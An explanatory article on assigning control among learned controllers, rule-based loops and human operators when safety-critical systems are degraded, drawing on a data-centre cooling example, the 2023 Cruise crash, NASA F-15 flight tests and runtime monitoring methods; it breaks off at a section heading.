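# Handing control between rule-based software, AI components and human operators when a system is degraded

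## Rule-based software, learned components and degraded modes

A degraded mode is a defined way of operating a system after it has lost something it normally relies on, such as a sensor, a network link, a pump, or the weather its designers planned for. Aircraft, cars, chemical plants and hospital equipment all have such modes. For decades these systems ran on rule-based software, in which engineers had written out every response. Many now also contain a learned component, which is software whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data. The two kinds of software fail in different ways, so when one becomes unreliable, the other or a person may have to take over. A handoff is the transfer of authority over a function from one holder to another.

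Suppose the owner of a data hall, a room full of servers, normally keeps it at 22°C and must never let it exceed 27°C. A learned controller sets the valves that admit chilled water to the air-cooling units. A conventional feedback loop on standby can set the same valves, and one operator watches. If cooling is lost, the servers heat the room by 0.5°C a minute. These figures are chosen for easy arithmetic, but learned controllers of this type exist. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes one that ran for a total of 2,000 hours in a working commercial data centre, setting both the valves and the fan speeds.

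### How a feedback loop sets a valve

A household thermostat follows a single rule: below the chosen temperature, heating on; above it, heating off. Industrial loops grade the response. The standby loop in the data hall measures the air temperature, subtracts the setpoint (the target value, 22°C) and computes a valve opening from the difference, which engineers call the error:

valve opening (%) = 40 + 10 × error + 1 × (error accumulated over time, in degree-minutes)

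Suppose the room jumps to 24°C. The error is 2 degrees, and the first two terms give 60%. If the room stays at 24°C for five minutes, the accumulated error reaches 10 degree-minutes and the valve opens to 70%. As the room cools, the error shrinks and the valve starts to close. Many loops add another term for how fast the error is changing, which makes them PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controllers. Zhan and colleagues report that most data centres still use conventional methods like these, with a loop for each cooling unit, and that staff tune the loops by hand and run them conservatively to prevent overheating.

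Larger plants add a layer of rules above the loops. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes this layer in two commercial facilities where DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane tested a learned controller. The rules, known as the sequence of operations, switch chillers and pumps on and off and give each loop its setpoint. All of this is written down, so an engineer who didn't write it can work out on paper what the valve will do at 35°C, even if the hall has never been that hot.

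### How a neural network sets a valve

A neural network also turns measurements into an output by arithmetic. Here is a very small one, where T is the number of degrees above 22°C and L is the server load as a fraction of its maximum:

a = max(0, 1.0 × T + 2.0 × L − 1.0)

b = max(0, −0.5 × T + 1.0 × L + 0.2)

valve opening (%) = 20 + 15 × a + 10 × b

At 23°C and 80% load, a is 1.6, b is 0.5 and the valve opens to 49%.

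The network differs from the feedback loop in where its nine numbers come from. In a real network, the numbers start at random values. A training program runs the network on past records, such as valve settings that held the hall at 22°C using little energy, and measures how far each output is from the recorded value. It then shifts every number slightly in the direction that reduces the total error, called the "loss", and repeats this many thousands of times. Networks that recognise objects in camera images have millions or billions of such numbers. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee report from the US National Academies, notes that training rarely brings the loss to zero. Even a network with zero loss on its training data is not guaranteed to perform well on new data.

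The learned controller in the Trane trials used its networks less directly. Every five minutes it generated up to 100,000 candidate combinations of settings. For each candidate, the networks used 50 sensor readings and the 12 proposed settings to predict the plant's energy use and 24 quantities that had to stay within limits. The program discarded candidates predicted to break a limit and usually sent the plant the remaining one with the best predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty.

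### Specified behaviour and fitted behaviour

Determinism does not distinguish rule-based software from learned software, although engineers often use "deterministic" as if it did. The small network above gives 49% every time it receives 23°C and 80% load, because its nine numbers stay fixed. The Trane controller's designers made its output vary by having it sometimes try a less promising setting to gather informative data, and by scheduling a daily retraining that changed its numbers overnight. Large language models usually vary because their engineers build randomness into the choice of output, as *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) explains. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote this guidance for industrial plants with eight partner agencies. The feedback loop gave two different valve openings at 24°C because its output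 depends on past error as well as the present reading.

Rule-based and learned components differ in how they get their behaviour. Engineers specify a rule-based controller and then write a program to match. For a learned component, according to the National Academies, the specification "is a set of training examples". Suppose the valve stands at 30% while the hall is at 26°C. If the feedback loop set the valve, an engineer can compare the program with its written specification and find either a coding mistake or a bad rule. If the network set it, the engineer has no written rule to check, only the training records, which may not include a hall at 26°C.

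The line between rule-based and learned components is a little blurred in practice. Somebody probably chose the 10 and the 1 in the loop's formula by watching how the room responded, which is a modest kind of fitting. But the loop has only three adjustable numbers, each with a known effect, so an engineer can test them one at a time, which nobody could do with a million.

### What each is good at, and how each fails

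Rules work well when engineers understand the process and a few measurements capture it, but badly in conditions the engineers left out. Luo and colleagues note that a chiller plant has an enormous number of possible setpoint combinations, and that the best one changes with the weather, the load and the age of the equipment. In *LC-Opt* (2025), a simulated benchmark for liquid-cooled data centres, a controller built on a standard industry rule set wasted cooling on idle servers, and temperatures went out of range as a result. The learned controllers in the same simulation allocated cooling according to each group's heat. Rule-based control can also fail when a sensor does. If the hall's thermometer sticks at its 22°C setpoint, the feedback loop computes an error of zero and leaves the valve alone while the servers overheat.

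Learned components do well where many measurements interact. In cooling, the evidence for this is mostly energy savings, and its quality varies. Luo and colleagues measured savings of about 9% and 13% in two three-month trials, compared with rules that had been tuned beforehand. Zhan and colleagues report 14 to 21%. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) claims around 30% for Google's own data centres, but that is the company's account of its own system. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) recounts that an earlier Google figure of 40% was criticised for lacking peer review and reproducibility. A review, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), concludes that evidence from deployment still lags behind the sophistication of the algorithms. A saving of 10 or 20% seems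 believable, but the owner of a data hall can learn almost nothing from it about how the controller behaves after a pump has failed.

The Trane trials show how a fitted model can go wrong without any obvious sign. At first the team had less than a year of records from the rule-based controller, which had chosen many of the same settings throughout. Networks trained on these records often predicted energy use from the sensor readings alone, regardless of the settings. This barely reduced their accuracy on the records, but it was a serious defect for control because the program's job was to compare settings. The team found the fault by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the prediction moved as cooling engineers expected. Part of the eventual remedy was to train only on data from the learned controller's own operation, although the rule-based controller had produced roughly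 ten times as much.

Degraded modes make this problem worse. Zhan and colleagues note that data-centre records cover a narrow range of conditions because conventional controllers generated them, and a well-run plant seldom fails. A learned controller may therefore have been trained on thousands of hours of data at 22°C but only a few minutes at 26°C with a chiller down, when the owner most needs to know what it will do.

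### Why learned components are hard to assure

The National Academies trace the difficulty to several properties of the technology. A model's outputs are statistical estimates, so some will be wrong. Nobody should trust a model on inputs outside the range its training data covers, but that range is hard to define for inputs such as camera images, and it is difficult to tell with existing methods whether a new input falls inside it. Inspecting the network's internal numbers does not reveal the gaps in coverage. An attacker can also exploit a model by changing its input in ways too small for a person to notice.

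To show the size of the shortfall, the National Academies compare two figures. The best image-recognition system they cite classifies 97.0% of pictures correctly on ImageNet, a standard test, while a common requirement for safety-critical systems is an error rate of one in a billion. An error rate of 3% is 30 million times too high. The comparison is loose, because the test counts mistakes per picture, safety standards commonly count dangerous failures per hour, and a cooling controller doesn't classify pictures. It also reflects knowledge as of the end of 2024, but a newer model that made a thousand times fewer mistakes would still miss the target by a factor of 30,000.

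The committee wants better learned components, with accuracy verified across all the conditions they will encounter. Until those exist, it says the surrounding system must achieve the required failure rate even though the learned component cannot. Extra sensors of a different type can help, as can mechanisms that detect a fault and engage a safeguard, such as a handoff.

### Envelopes, monitors and fallbacks

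Every component has an operating envelope, the range of conditions in which engineers have shown that it works. A learned component's envelope can be no wider than the conditions its training and test data cover. In rule-based software, a feedback loop tuned with two pumps running may respond too slowly with only one.

Control should not always pass from the learned component to the rules, because the better controller depends on the fault. Some faults can push the learned controller outside its operating envelope while the feedback loop stays well inside its own. In the server rooms that Zhan and colleagues studied, the learned controller typically took in about 80 values, whereas a simple loop may need only one thermometer. If a network fault cuts off most of the sensors, the loop is the better choice. If the loop's own thermometer drifts, the learned controller may be better, since the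 one in the Trane trials coped with a certain amount of sensor miscalibration.

A monitor is a check that runs during operation and can call for a handoff. A fallback controller is a simpler controller that takes over when the main one is no longer reliable, and ideally engineers have verified its behaviour in advance. The Google system that Gamble and Gao described had both. A local control system checked every action from the learned controller against its own limits, and the data centre could return to its conventional rules automatically or on an operator's order. In the Trane buildings, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), control went back to the sequence of operations whenever the learned controller had no safe action available. This could happen even when the plant was working normally, because Luo and colleagues found that their limits sometimes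 contradicted one another and ruled out every candidate action.

In a degraded mode, a system keeps performing its function in a reduced form, whereas in a full stop it ceases to perform it. A factory can often cut the power to a robot arm and leave it harmlessly still. The data hall can't be stopped harmlessly, because stopping the cooling makes matters worse, and stopping the servers removes the heat but also ends the service that customers pay for. With one of two chillers out of service, for example, the owner might move some of the computing work elsewhere and hold the room at 20°C, if the remaining chiller can manage it. The extra cooling uses more energy, but it gives four more minutes if the second chiller fails and the room warms at 0.5°C a minute.

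### The four decisions

From 22°C, a complete loss of cooling leaves ten minutes before the hall reaches 27°C. The learned controllers at Google and in the Trane trials computed new settings every five minutes. On that cycle, a fault just after a reading could warm the hall by 2.5°C before the next one, and half the available time would be gone. The owner therefore has to settle four things before anything breaks:

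1. **Who takes over.** The answer may be the feedback loop, the operator, or the learned controller with narrower limits on what it may do, and a lost sensor may call for a different answer from a failed pump.
2. **When.** A handoff at 23°C leaves eight minutes and one at 25°C leaves four. An early switch will sometimes remove a controller that was working properly, and the plant then gives up its energy savings for nothing.
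3. **How.** The standby loop may compute a valve opening far from the current one, or carry accumulated error from hours ago, so that the valve lurches at the moment of transfer. The owner also needs a procedure for giving control back.
4. **What the operator must know.** At a minimum this means which controller currently holds the valves, what has failed and how long remains, together with the signs by which to tell one kind of failure from another. The operator also needs enough practice to run the valves by hand, and CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose that skill.

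## Deciding who holds control in each degraded condition

The owner of the data hall can decide most handoffs before anything breaks. The first step is to list the functions that must be performed, which in this hall are setting the chilled-water valves and deciding how much work the servers do. Server load is included because the valves only distribute the cooling that the chillers produce. When the chillers can't keep up, the only remedy is to produce less heat. For each function, the owner lists what could be lost, works out what each candidate for control could still use, and names the one that will hold control.

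Who should hold control in each condition depends on how the plant's parts are connected. Suppose the learned controller runs on a supplier's computers in another city and receives about 80 readings over the network. The feedback loop runs in a small control box beside the valves and has its own thermometer. The learned controller's settings also reach the valves through this box. The hall has two chillers and four air-cooling units with one valve each. The operator has a screen and can turn the valves by hand.

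### What can be lost

Equipment failures are easy to list. A sensor can stop or drift, a network link can drop, and a computer can crash. An actuator, the device that carries out a command, can jam. The list should also cover the operator, who may be ill or busy with another alarm.

The loss of familiar conditions is easier to overlook, because it can happen while every component still works. Suppose the owner installs denser servers in spring and a heatwave arrives in July. No past record combines that load with that weather, so the learned controller is outside its operating envelope even though every reading on the operator's screen is correct. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) argues that the most serious weaknesses of AI in infrastructure come less from outright malfunction than from designs that fail to anticipate surprise. The paper's argument is conceptual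 and it reports no tests, but the Cruise crash described below fits it well.

### What each candidate still has

The owner asks four things about each candidate:

1. Can it still measure what it needs?
2. Has anyone shown that it works in the new conditions?
3. Do its commands still reach equipment that responds?
4. Can it act in the time left?

A "no" to any of these questions rules the candidate out. If several candidates remain and one of them already has control, that one keeps it, since every handoff carries some risk. If none remains, the plant goes to a safe stop, a shutdown that follows a prepared sequence. In the hall, a program would shut down the servers, starting with those doing the least important work.

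If the network fails, the learned controller can't receive readings or send settings. The operator's screen goes blank, though the operator could still walk to the hall and read the temperature on a wall thermometer. The loop is unaffected because its thermometer and the valves connect directly to the box, so it takes over the valves.

If a chiller fails, the owner has to consider both functions. Suppose the remaining chiller can remove 60% of the heat. The room then warms at 40% of the usual 0.5°C a minute, or 0.2°C a minute, and takes 25 minutes to go from 22°C to 27°C. Neither controller can prevent this, since opening the valves further won't produce more cooling. Cutting the server load by 40% would stop the warming. Choosing which customers' work to move requires judgement, and 25 minutes is long enough for a person to decide. The owner therefore gives the operator control of the server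 load. As a backup, a program starts shedding work automatically if the room reaches 25°C, which would take 15 minutes from the failure.

"The operator" is still too vague an entry, because a person can hold authority in several ways. Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish four arrangements. In the first, the system runs without people, which suits tasks such as balancing an electricity grid within milliseconds. In the second, a person supervises the system and can override it. In the third, the system needs a person's approval before it acts, which they recommend for decisions with serious consequences, such as restoring service after an outage. In the fourth, which they propose for crises, people set the goals and limits. Sharma and Pursiainen expect a single installation to switch between these arrangements or run several at once. In the chiller example, the operator approves each transfer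 of work until the room reaches 25°C, and after that can only override the program.

### The table for the cooling plant

The table below applies the four questions to nine conditions.

| What the plant loses | Learned controller | Feedback loop | Operator | Who holds control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | No readings, no way to send settings | Unaffected | Blank screen, access on foot | Loop |
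| Supplier's computers | Stopped | Unaffected | Unaffected | Loop |
| Loop's thermometer | About 80 other readings | No valid error to compute | Other readings on screen | Learned controller, with the operator ready to turn valves by hand |
| Familiar conditions (new servers, heatwave) | All readings, no evidence that it works | All inputs, same valves and pumps | Unaffected | Loop, with the operator cutting load if the room warms |
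| One valve of four (jammed) | Predictions assume four working valves | Three-quarters of the usual effect | Can free the valve by hand | Loop on three valves, operator on the fourth |
| Control box | Can compute, but its settings can't reach the valves | Stopped | Can turn valves by hand | Operator |
| One chiller | Few records of this condition | Can hold the valves open | 25 minutes to choose which work to move | Loop for the valves, operator for server load |
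| Both chillers | Nothing to distribute | Nothing to distribute | 10 minutes at most | Safe stop by program |
| Operator | Unaffected | Unaffected | Absent | Learned controller, with the loop as fallback |

These assignments follow from the hall's invented layout, and different wiring would change them. The loop has control when a valve jams because its formula includes an accumulated-error term. Three valves cool the room less than four, so the room stays warm longer, the error accumulates, and the loop opens the working valves further without needing a signal that one has jammed.

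When the loop's thermometer fails, the learned controller stays in control, but the plant has lost its fallback. An owner who lists only the faults that require a handoff would miss this condition, and the operator might not find out until the learned controller also fails. The owner could set a time limit, for example by requiring a return to manual control if the thermometer isn't replaced within a day.

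Every row of the table that relies on the operator needs a second version for hours when nobody is on site. For a failed control box, that version is a safe stop. Nine conditions form 36 possible pairs, and the owner is unlikely to analyse them all, so a safe stop is a workable default for any combination the table doesn't cover.

### Why a fallback must not depend on what has failed

Suppose the learned controller fails on one day in a thousand, and the loop is broken one in every thousand times the plant needs it. If the two faults are independent, the hall loses both controllers on one day in a million. If each controller is just as reliable but one in ten of the faults that stop the learned controller also stops the loop, the hall loses both on about one day in ten thousand, a hundred times as often.

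The owner can find such shared dependencies by tracing each candidate back to its power supply, sensors, computer, network and actuators. In the hall, this shows that both controllers depend on the control box. Because the learned controller's settings pass through the box, it can reject dangerous ones, as Google's local control system did. But a single fault in the box stops both controllers, leaving only manual control by the operator. A second box with its own power supply would fix this at extra cost.

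Buying a product can create a dependency that the owner doesn't know about. CISA warns that some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection. It advises plant owners to ask suppliers whether a product can run on site without continuous access to the internet or the supplier's cloud, and to state in contracts when the operator can switch AI features off.

Separate computers won't help if the learned controller and the loop both read the same faulty thermometer. Likewise, if the software chooses a fallback based on perception that has just gone wrong, it may choose the wrong one, as happened in San Francisco in 2023.

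### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis with remote staff on call. After the crash, it hired the engineering firm Exponent, which relied on data from Cruise, to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) published the partly redacted findings with a law firm's report on Cruise's dealings with regulators. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, independently reanalysed the published material and combined its separate timelines.

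At about 9:29 pm a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car began braking a quarter of a second before it hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after impact. About a twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

Cruise had a table of degraded states, much like the one for the cooling plant. It ranked them by how well the car could still drive:

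- In state 1, with a harmless fault, the car could work to the end of its shift.
- In state 2 it could finish its trip under stricter limits and return for repair.
- In state 3 it pulled over to a safe place at the side of the road.
- In state 4 a secondary driving system took over, slowing the car gradually and steering it away from places such as junctions.
- In state 5 the car stopped quickly in its lane.

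None of these states applied when the car hit the pedestrian, because none of its equipment had failed. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. A separate collision protocol set the response according to what the car had hit and where. It called for an emergency stop after the most severe collisions and a stop in the outermost lane, away from moving traffic, after less severe ones.

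The software's choice of fallback depended on the same object tracking that had lost the pedestrian, and then on a faulty map. To locate the impact, the software used the positions of nearby objects it had tracked just before contact. The pedestrian was so close to the car that its lidar, which measures distance with laser light, could detect only her raised leg. The software placed her at the side of the car and recorded a side collision, so the protocol called for a stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane and had no need to move, but because a lane edge was mislabelled on its stored map, the software failed to detect this and rejected the spot.

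The car finally stopped because of its wheel sensors, which did not depend on the lidar or the map. As the pedestrian's body resisted the movement, the left rear wheel turned out of step with the others. This mismatch put the car into a degraded state 5.8 seconds after the impact, and it came to rest three seconds later. Koopman notes that without this response the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. He also notes that the report calls the response an immediate stop, although the state is described as gradual slowing.

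Remote staff could not have prevented the dragging because, according to Koopman, the car was already pulling over when they connected, within five seconds of the impact. He argues that the car should have needed their permission to move again, because its recent data showed that it had probably struck a pedestrian and then lost track of her. Exponent similarly concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

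There were reasons to pull over, since a car standing in a traffic lane can cause another crash and San Francisco had already complained about Cruise cars obstructing streets and emergency crews. The industry calls the stopped state a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop intended to reduce the risk of a crash, not necessarily to the lowest level available. Standing still would have been tolerable whether the collision was frontal or from the side, while pulling over was tolerable only if the software had located the impact correctly. When a diagnosis is uncertain, the better default is an action that remains acceptable if the diagnosis is wrong. In the data hall, if one thermometer reads 22°C and another 26°C, opening the valves protects the servers if the room is really at 26°C and wastes some energy if it is at 22°C.

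### When the rules no longer fit

In most rows of the cooling table, control moves away from the learned controller or stays with something simpler. Control could also move to a learned controller, because a rule-based controller relies on assumptions about how the machine responds, and damage can make those assumptions false. NASA tested this idea in flight in 2006 on a heavily modified F-15 fighter. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes one set of tests, in which the flight computer held the left stabilator still. The stabilators are the movable tail surfaces that provide most of the aircraft's pitch and roll control.

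The aircraft's conventional controller used a simplified mathematical model to calculate how far to move each surface and a PID loop to correct the remaining error. With one stabilator frozen, a command to raise the nose produced half the expected turning force and also rolled the aircraft. In flight, moving the stick forwards or backwards caused more roll than pitch.

NASA added three small neural networks, one each for pitch, roll and yaw. Each multiplied its inputs by adjustable weights and added the results to the conventional controller's command. The networks had no advance knowledge of the failure. They learned in flight from the difference between how the aircraft moved and how it should have moved, and updated every weight 80 times a second:

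change in weight = −G × (error × input + L × |error| × weight) × 0.0125 seconds

G sets the speed of learning, and the term with L pulls the weight back towards zero so it doesn't grow without limit. The networks ignored errors below a threshold set 20% above the errors seen in simulated manoeuvres with an undamaged aircraft.

The engineers limited the networks' authority by capping their weights. They also ran the networks on a separate research processor and put the limits and safety monitors on the flight-critical processors, so a crash of the research processor would not disable the checks on it. The networks always shared control with the rules, an option that is easy to overlook when answering the four questions. A cooling plant could share control in the same way by letting the learned controller adjust the loop's valve opening by no more than 10 percentage points.

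Two test pilots flew in formation with another aircraft, first with no failure, then with the frozen stabilator, and then with both the frozen stabilator and the networks switched on. The networks generally improved the pitch response, but they also made the aircraft prone to pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft and make the rocking worse. In a summary of the programme, Bosworth attributed this to an interaction between the pilot's adaptation and the system's. He reported that the only safety disengagements followed very aggressive pilot inputs.

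A second series made the aircraft less stable by changing how its canards, small wings near the nose, responded to the angle of the airflow. Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, measured the stability margin that remained without the networks. At the mildest setting in his results, the strength of the control loop could have fallen by about 46% before the aircraft became unstable, and at the most severe by only about 7%. The networks improved the margins, but their weights kept changing as the pilot manoeuvred instead of settling. NASA had not yet flown the most severe setting with the networks on.

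*Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, by Burken, Hanson and colleagues on the follow-up project, reports that the earlier flights had shown potential for improvement after destabilising damage, but little or none after control-surface failures. Those failures included the frozen stabilator, even though it seems an ideal case for a learned component because the conventional model was plainly wrong. The flights tested simple networks on one aircraft with simulated faults, so the results don't settle what a newer system could do, but they give an owner good reason to test the exact failure before writing "learned controller" in the last column.

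A learned component can also help without taking control. If the loop's thermometer fails, a model could estimate the missing temperature from the other 80 readings and pass it to the loop, whose rules would still set the valves. The estimate's accuracy depends on relationships in the training records, which might not hold if a fault alters the airflow. The estimate also couldn't serve as an independent check on those 80 readings, because the model derives it from them.

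### The objection that training data are thinnest here

The scarcity of failure records is a reason against giving a learned component control in a degraded mode. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI supports routine prediction well but struggles with new situations that differ from its training, and that its behaviour may then become unpredictable without human oversight. The problem is not limited to rare disasters. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of learned robotics, that a skill may fail when the task, the surroundings or the robot's own body changes, and that several changes at once make it hard to tell what needs to adapt.

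The objection is strong when a fault changes the equipment or the readings. A failed chiller changes how the room responds to the valves, so records from normal operation are a poor guide. But if the loop's thermometer fails, the learned controller still has the same 80 readings and the same chillers, so its training data are still relevant. For each row, an owner should therefore ask whether the fault has changed anything the learned controller measures or acts on.

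Rule-based software has a milder form of the same weakness, for example when a control loop tuned for two pumps has to work with one, but an engineer can calculate the effect from the formula and choose better settings beforehand. Sharma and Pursiainen note that stress and too much information also degrade human decisions in a crisis, although people remain better at interpreting a situation that nobody foresaw.

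The F-15 networks learned during the failure itself, which avoided the shortage of recorded data but meant experimenting on a damaged aircraft while the pilot was also adapting. A cooling plant with ten minutes to spare and settings that change every five would leave almost no time to learn. When a condition changes the plant, control should by default go to the loop or a person, and to the learned controller only if it has already been tested in that condition.

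### What official guidance asks for

CISA's December 2025 guidance similarly recommends that plant owners ensure every process using AI has a failsafe that reverts to conventional automation or manual control. It says owners should also set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, such as when the AI's outputs fall below performance or safety limits. They should also update their existing safety and incident procedures to cover the new ways the AI can fail and how to bypass or replace it.

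CISA is blunter about language models, which it says "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants. Its reasons are that AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information. In the data hall, this rules out using a language model to choose between the loop and a safe stop. Using one to summarise alarms for the operator would be less risky, but a false summary could still lead the operator to the wrong row of the table.

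CISA also wants owners to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a person involved in the decision. If the hall followed this literally, the operator would have to approve a valve setting every five minutes, or 288 a day, and would soon approve them out of habit. For AI that actively changes control logic, CISA suggests adding points where a person can intervene, based on safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes of state. The hall could likewise ask for approval only when the temperature is above 24°C or two thermometers disagree.

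The guidance is voluntary and lets each owner choose the thresholds. It addresses failures of the AI, so it is little help when the conventional controller has failed and the learned one still works. Sharma and Pursiainen cite two international technical documents on related topics. ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers using non-AI safety functions around equipment that AI controls, and ISO/IEC TS 8200 covers whether people can observe an AI system and take control from it.

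EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07) in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA intends to apply them first to the areas of aviation that the Act names, and perhaps later to others.

The Act divides authority only in general terms. Sharma and Pursiainen explain that it permits fully automated operation but requires that people can oversee a high-risk system. Where relevant, the system must have built-in limits that it cannot override and must respond to its human operator, and the people overseeing it must have the necessary competence, training and authority. EASA's announcement of NPA 2025-07 does not assign particular functions to pilots, controllers or software. In June 2026 the agency's page still presented the specifications as a proposal.

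## Detecting that the learned component is unreliable

A table of who takes over is useful only if the plant can detect which row applies. A simple program can detect a dropped network link because readings stop arriving. But when denser servers and a heatwave push the learned controller outside its operating envelope, it still sends a valve setting every five minutes. A bad setting looks much like a good one and raises no alarm. Monitors have to infer these silent failures from indirect signs, none of which catches every failure.

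### How wrong is too wrong

No learned component is exactly right, so engineers first have to decide how large an error makes it unreliable. Much of the evidence on monitors comes from aircraft taxiing. A camera on the wing films the runway, a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline, and a conventional controller steers. Boeing has demonstrated learned taxiing on a Cessna Caravan, as Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*. Boeing's main requirement for its taxiing network, TaxiNet, was to keep the aircraft within 1.5 m of the centreline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020).

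Researchers have set different error thresholds for the network's own estimates. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) counted an estimate as faulty if it was off by more than 1.3 m or 7 degrees. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) used 1 m or 5 degrees. The right threshold depends on how much error the rest of the system can tolerate. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, NASA, 2024) found that two networks with visible errors both steered satisfactorily in simulation, because the controller was robust enough to tolerate the errors. For the data hall, suppose the learned controller forecasts the room temperature five minutes ahead, and the owner considers the controller unreliable when the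 forecast is wrong by more than 1°C.

### Health checks

A health check tests whether equipment is running and sending believable signals. In the hall, a program in the control box could check every minute that all 80 readings have arrived, that each has changed slightly, and that a new valve setting has arrived in the last six minutes. A working thermometer's reading varies by a few hundredths of a degree, so one that reports exactly 22.00°C for ten minutes is probably stuck. The program would detect a lost reading within a minute but a stuck one only after ten, by which time a hall without cooling would have reached its limit.

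He and Schumann wrote similar rules for the runway camera. Their monitor checked the rules against signals read once a second. The rules required a working camera and an image that was not too dark, too bright or too blurred. Another rule covered dirt on the lens. In simulation, the harm depended on where the dirt appeared in the image, and the one of the two networks that performed better overall was also more sensitive to dirt. When dirt appeared in a critical spot, the monitor switched to the other network.

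Health checks use few resources, and an engineer can verify them like any other rule-based software. They miss every failure in which all the parts work, including the heatwave failure.

### Limits on outputs

An engineer can also write down which outputs make no sense. The hall's monitor might reject a valve opening below 30% when the servers are above 80% load, or a jump of more than 40 percentage points from one setting to the next. The NASA rules required the network's position estimate to stay within bounds, to keep changing and not to jump about. One rule raised an alarm if the aircraft was near the right edge of the runway and pointed further right for more than ten seconds.

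A range limit catches an out-of-range output the first time it occurs, before it reaches the valves. But it misses wrong values that are within range, such as a valve opening of 50% when the room needs 70%, or a position estimate that is consistently 2 m off.

A more ambitious check calculates where an output would lead. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car in *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*. Twenty times a second, a program used equations of motion to work out everywhere the current command could take the car, and a safety controller took over if the car could hit an obstacle. The method works with any learned controller, but it needs an accurate model of the car and knowledge of its environment, and a fault can make either wrong.

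Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) raises the question of whether engineers can build monitors that are simpler to verify than the network itself. They can for valve limits, but it is much harder for camera images, because there is seldom a conventional way to find the runway in a picture and check the network's answer.

### Resemblance to the training data

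A monitor can instead test whether the input is one the component has learned to handle. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues built a simple version for a network that finds runways in landing images, described in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026). They measured four properties of every training image: brightness, colour saturation, visual disorder and the amount of edge detail. For each property, they fitted a curve to the values and marked off the extremes, such as the outermost 1%. In operation, the monitor raised an alarm if any property of an image fell in the extremes.

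The check needs only the current input, so it can raise an alarm before the network produces an output. But testing each property separately misses unfamiliar combinations. Suppose the hall's records include 35°C days with the servers half loaded and winter days at full load, but no 35°C days at full load. Such a day would still pass both the temperature and load tests.

An autoencoder can catch some of these combinations. It is a second network that learns to compress each input into a few numbers and then rebuild the original. It usually rebuilds familiar inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the rebuilding error serves as a score for how unfamiliar an input is. Because the autoencoder is also a learned component, it can miss some unfamiliar inputs.

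Sometimes the time of day is enough to tell when a learned component is unreliable. He and Schumann analysed a network trained only on images taken at 9 am. In the afternoon the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway and the system effectively stopped working, so they added a rule that allowed it to operate only between 9 am and 2:30 pm.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes detecting a situation the model has never seen from tracking how the data as a whole change over time. If worn pumps lower the hall's water flow by 1% a month, no single reading looks odd, so the owner has to compare this season's readings with last year's. This comparison takes weeks, and the usual remedy is to retrain the model.

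### The model's own uncertainty

Many networks produce a confidence score with each answer, and the simplest monitor raises an alarm when the score is low. This needs almost no extra computation, but Dario and colleagues note that networks often give high confidence scores to wrong answers.

One improvement is to train several networks from different random starting numbers and compare their forecasts. If five networks all forecast between 22.1 and 22.4°C, the input is probably similar to the training data, whereas forecasts ranging from 21 to 26°C mean it probably isn't. The networks run in parallel, so the check adds computation but little delay. However, they all learned from the same records, so they can agree on a wrong forecast.

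Other monitors use the network's internal numbers. Dario and colleagues recorded the numbers just before the output for every runway the network had located correctly in training, sorted them into groups and noted the range of each number within each group. The monitor raised an alarm when a new detection's numbers lay outside all these ranges.

Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a margin around each new forecast. Suppose the owner runs the learned controller on 1,000 hours that it didn't train on, and 95% of its forecasts are within 0.6°C of the true temperature. The margin is then 0.6°C, and a forecast of 26.5°C raises an alarm because the room could pass 27°C. The 95% holds only while conditions resemble those 1,000 hours. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) compares two extensions. Robust conformal prediction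 keeps its guarantee if the change in conditions stays within a preset bound, but nobody could know in advance what bound to set for a broken chiller. Adaptive conformal prediction works under any change but gives a slightly weaker guarantee. It adjusts the margin as true values come in, so in the hall the margin would always lag by at least five minutes.

### Disagreement

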